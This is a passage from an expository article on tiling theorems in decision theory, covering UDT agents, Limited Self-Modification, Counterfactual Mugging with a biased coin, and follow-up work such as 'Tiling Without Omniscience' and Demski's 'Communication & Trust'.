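Limited Self-Modification excludes the original switch, which changes the agent's choice on both faces of the coin. A switch that changed the choice on only one face would be useless to an agent that expects to choose $10, because the agent would then choose $20 on one face and $10 on the other and get nothing.

The game with four lights, where all X pays $20 and all Y pays $10, shows why this restriction matters. An agent that firmly expects to press Y every time can meet all five assumptions. Action Coordination concerns only two situations at a time, and with the other two answers fixed at Y, the best pair is Y and Y. The agent therefore has no reason to force any single answer to X, as the theorem implies, but it would change all four answers at once if it could, because that would raise its payoff from $10 to $20.

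The theorem can therefore show only that an agent wouldn't make a certain kind of change, not that its policy is good. According to the paper, Limited Self-Modification can probably be relaxed considerably, but some limit is likely to remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of permanently changing itself in a finite time. With four lights, allowing larger changes would give this agent a reason to rewrite itself, unless the coordination assumption also became stronger.

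### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

An agent with limited computing power can't know all the consequences of its beliefs. Demski and his co-authors would like to build on logical induction. But a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so an agent shouldn't always act on its earliest beliefs.

They illustrate what they want with another version of Counterfactual Mugging. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses first. The stakes are again $10 and $100, but Omega now asks for the $10 on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those particular practice tosses, the agent should pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten practice tosses, it should pay if nine were heads (probability 10/12) but not if all ten were (probability 11/12). If Omega instead averages over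 all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw.

The authors want an agent to use what it learns by thinking in the same way, and to ignore it only when it has a good reason to. They propose treating all of the agent's beliefs at a given moment as its observation. They conjecture that this, with some further conditions, would lead to a more realistic theorem for UDT1.0, but they haven't proved one.

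*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an online manuscript, claims further progress. It has no named author, date or sign of peer review, so its proofs are best treated as unchecked. It describes the original theorem as assuming a coherent prior and logical omniscience, meaning knowledge of every logical consequence of one's beliefs. This description is misleading, because an agent could meet both assumptions, expect to press red twice, and still want to rewrite itself.

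The manuscript first lets the assumption Faith in Joint Argmax fail by some amount. The proof uses the assumption only once, so rewriting can be better than the best ordinary action by at most that amount. In the example of the agent that doubts its calculation, the amount is $1.

The agent then faces the same decision over many rounds and learns from the results. The manuscript argues that its average error shrinks towards zero. This can happen even if individual errors don't shrink. For example, an agent that misjudged by $1 on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would have an average error of about one cent after 1,024 rounds.

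Learning doesn't remove the coordination problem, though. The manuscript's first result requires one action to be best whatever the agent does in the other situation, and the coin game has no such action. The result also requires the agent's beliefs about its action in the other situation to stay the same whichever option it considers. If those beliefs change, even an action that is always better can look worse, as it did in the earlier game with two separate prizes.

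*Tiling Without Omniscience* offers two ways to drop the condition on beliefs. One is to require that the action the agent actually takes be a best response to everything it might do in the other situation. This still excludes the coin game, since taking either $10 or $20 is a bad choice if the twin takes the other amount. According to the manuscript, such an agent also may not reach the best policy.

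The other is for the agent to commit to exploring. It tries every pair of actions infinitely often, but on a shrinking share of rounds. In a repeated coin game it would learn that the four pairs pay $20, $10, nothing and nothing, and would settle on $20. The manuscript presents this as tiling without any assumption about the payoffs, but the agent it describes is much closer to UDT1.1 than to UDT1.0. That agent estimates the value of every pair of actions and picks the best, and with two situations, a pair of actions is a whole policy. Exploring also takes many rounds, so it can't help an agent that plays once.

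Demski's later paper, *Communication & Trust*, takes a different approach. He calls it an incremental improvement in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026). The original paper had a separate class of self-modifying actions that always worked, whereas in the new one any action might disrupt the agent's computation. In *Research Reflections* (2025), he wrote that the new paper "leaves much to be desired" but is progress, and noted similarities to UDT1.01. According to his *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), the idea came from Scott Garrabrant, who suggested letting UDT instances communicate. Demski also mentions there that his first proof sketch was wrong.

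Communication would help in the button game. If the agent could leave itself a note saying which button it had pressed, it would press the same one on its second turn. Knowing this, it would press green first and get $10. The coin game is harder, because the agent that sees heads can't leave a note for the one that sees tails.
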